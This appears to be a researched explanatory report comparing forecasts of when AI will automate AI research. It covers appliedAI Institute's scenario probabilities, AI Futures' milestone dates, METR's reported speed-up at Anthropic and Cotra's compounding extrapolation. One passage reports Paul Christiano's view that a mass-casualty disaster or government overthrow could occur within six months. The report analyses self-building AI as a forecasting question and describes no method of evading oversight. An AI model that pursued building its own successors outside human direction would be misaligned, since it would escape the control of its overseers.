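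Only appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) attaches probabilities to a whole set of scenarios. The German institute considers three speeds of progress over 36 months. In August 2026, it put the probability of a plateau at 5%, continued progress at 50% and accelerated progress at 45%. It uses AI to monitor the news for relevant signals, and its experts review the assessments.

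| Set | Closest to a stall | Closest to directed automation | Closest to self-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| CFG | Plateau | Big AI | Scenarios with fast, automated research |
| appliedAI Institute | Plateau (5%) | Continued pace (50%) | Accelerated pace (45%) |

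The institute's accelerated projection, at 45%, includes any future in which AI substantially speeds up AI research, even if people direct all of that research, so 45% is not the probability that AI will build its successors. Directed automation could fall under either of the two faster projections. The 5% is easier to interpret, because a plateau in which capability improves only marginally closely resembles the stall scenario. However, it covers only three years, and a stall could begin later.

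### Dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes dates for three milestones.

An "automated coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. People could still choose every research direction at that point, so this milestone falls under the scenario of automation directed by people.

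A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is closer to AI that builds its successors, but the comparison leaves out using both together. A company that had passed it might still want people to set the direction, if their judgement added anything.

A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually everything, but an AI system could build its successor without being that good at medicine or law.

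The table gives these forecasts and others relevant to the three scenarios. Each range runs from the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 10% likely to have happened to the date by which it is 90% likely.

| Question | Forecaster and date | Answer | Scenario it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve only marginally for three years? | appliedAI Institute, August 2026 | 5% | Stall |
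| When will there be an automated coder? | Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | Directed automation |
| Same | Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | Directed automation |
| Same | Eli Lifland, August 2026 | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | Directed automation |
| Will an AI model fully train its successor by the end of 2028? | Jack Clark, May 2026 | At least 60% | Self-building |
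| Will there be a superhuman AI researcher in 2027? | AI Futures, November 2026 | Likely | Self-building |
| Same | thezvi, November 2026 | Somewhat below 50% | Self-building |
| Will there be a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028? | AI Futures, November 2026 | 35% to 65% | Beyond self-building |

The August ranges also include the possibility of a stall. Lifland gives a 10% chance that no automated coder will exist before October 2070. The forecast assumes that companies go as fast as they technically can, so he must be allowing for a technical or economic obstacle that lasts for decades, rather than a political pause.

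The August forecasts rely partly on a simple calculation, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolating METR's task horizons. Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They instead estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers, a factor they call uplift, and assume that the excess over one grows exponentially:

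time = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d is the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach the threshold in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is disputed. An uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, gives September 2027. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study that probably underestimated the effect, gives May 2029.

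### Who changed their view in November

METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, changed several forecasts within days. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August version of AI Futures' model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's report that AI was already doing so. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

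They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research productivity gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
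| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Some depend on METR's estimate, and others depend on Anthropic's ratings of its own work or on its employees' impressions.

The February date also assumes that the 1.7-fold speed-up is real. Suppose a forecaster began with the old model's 4% probability that it was, and believed that an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the forecaster should think the speed-up only 25% likely to be real. Lifland and colleagues trust METR more than their old model and have begun looking for what was wrong with the model. This is reasonable, but it means that much of the change comes from a single, heavily redacted report. They also published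 quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Benjamin Todd also used Anthropic's figures. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through Anthropic's figures of about 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August reaches 95% in January 2028. An S-curve through the same points reaches 95% in early March 2027. Neither projection gives a date for AI that builds its successors, because people still supervise the work in this category. The share that AI did entirely alone was zero in August, so there is no trend to extend.

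Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, went further. Speaking for himself, he saw a "reasonable chance" that, six months later, a disaster would kill very many people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier. Most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

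*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his view. Thezvi's own forecast changed little. He would find it surprising, though not shocking, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He thinks others should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. But outsiders had good reason to wait for confirmation from someone other than the companies.

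### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

Cotra first estimates how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If capability advanced twice as fast as before while compute grew no faster, algorithms must have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if algorithms provide 60% of progress and improve 2.7 times as fast, capability advances about twice as fast (0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 ≈ 2). She uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

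Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have grown by the square of the overall speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10, close to the 12-fold gain in the Anthropic staff's informal polls.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. A simple example shows how this could lead to superintelligence within a year. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth doubles the pace again, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks. Ten years' worth then takes just under 12 months. The answer changes a great deal with the strength of the compounding:

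| Effect of each year's worth of progress on the pace | Time for ten years' worth |
|---|---|
| Doubles it | 12 months |
| Raises it by 20% | 2.5 years |
| Leaves it unchanged | 5 years |
| Lowers it by 10% | 8.4 years |

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. It also depends on an estimate of how far today's models are from superintelligence, and nobody knows whether closing that gap would take three years or thirty at the old pace of progress.

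Her own reasoning shows why the acceleration might not compound. As new ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to grow just to hold the pace at double, and the pace rises only if that help grows faster than the difficulty. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that the pace is rising.

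OpenAI's data are a stronger objection. In November, the company published more detailed data than METR had been able to release about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress, Mother Jones reports, even though many of its employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI reliably made progress compound, OpenAI's progress should compound too. Anthropic may be ahead or use its agents better, but OpenAI's finding makes it risky to assume that one company's trend applies to the whole industry.

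Naam uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI Futures' recent forecasts are too fast. But he includes little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence is therefore stronger against a forecast for AI in general than against Cotra's claim about Anthropic.

Other sceptics point out that recent gains came with enormous increases in spending and compute, and that these increases may not continue. Even if faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, the extrapolation might fail if money or chips ran short.

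### Why the answers differ

The forecasts are often about different events. Clark's is about an AI model training its successor. This might be possible before a company would prefer AI to the best human researchers, because a model could follow a known training method without having much judgment about which research ideas are promising.

AI Futures also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may partly explain the gap between its forecast and thezvi's. For example, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays it beyond 2027, the overall chance is 45%.

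The forecasters also had different evidence. The OECD paper was finished before Claude Opus 4.6 existed, and the appliedAI Institute made its estimate three months before METR's report. Kokotajlo and Lifland had newer evidence in August and worked from the same model and data, but their medians for an automated coder were still 26 months apart. Forecasters had to rely largely on judgement to estimate how long the remaining obstacles would last.

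Most of the forecasts of automated research by 2027 come from a small circle of people who influence each other. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for their comments, and she and Christiano are married. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which made AI Futures widely known, tells a detailed story of AI automating its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because the remaining probability was spread over many later years. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, compared the story to an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was about a four-in-five chance that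 reality would be slower.

So far, AI progress has been slower than in the AI 2027 story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and AI Futures gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, this period would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 90%, it would start in March 2027 and end in spring 2028.

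In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the story. This estimate and the earlier grades can both be right, because the grades averaged many kinds of prediction, while the estimate covers only how much AI speeds up research. That speed-up matters most for what happens next, but it is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

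AI Futures has moved its dates both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, its model put superintelligence in 2034, while Kokotajlo himself predicted "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. His median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and to November 2027 by August.

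The April change came partly from faster progress on METR's tests and partly from Kokotajlo lowering his threshold for expecting an automated coder. He had required AI to complete tasks that take people three years, with 80% success. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

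Forecasters who expected slower change have also made errors. Greenblatt, for example, forecast a much smaller speed-up than METR found. Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* reports that Cotra came third among more than 400 participants in a survey of forecasts about AI in 2025, which is some evidence of skill. But forecasting a single year gives little practice in judging whether an acceleration will compound, which nobody has yet been able to observe in AI research.
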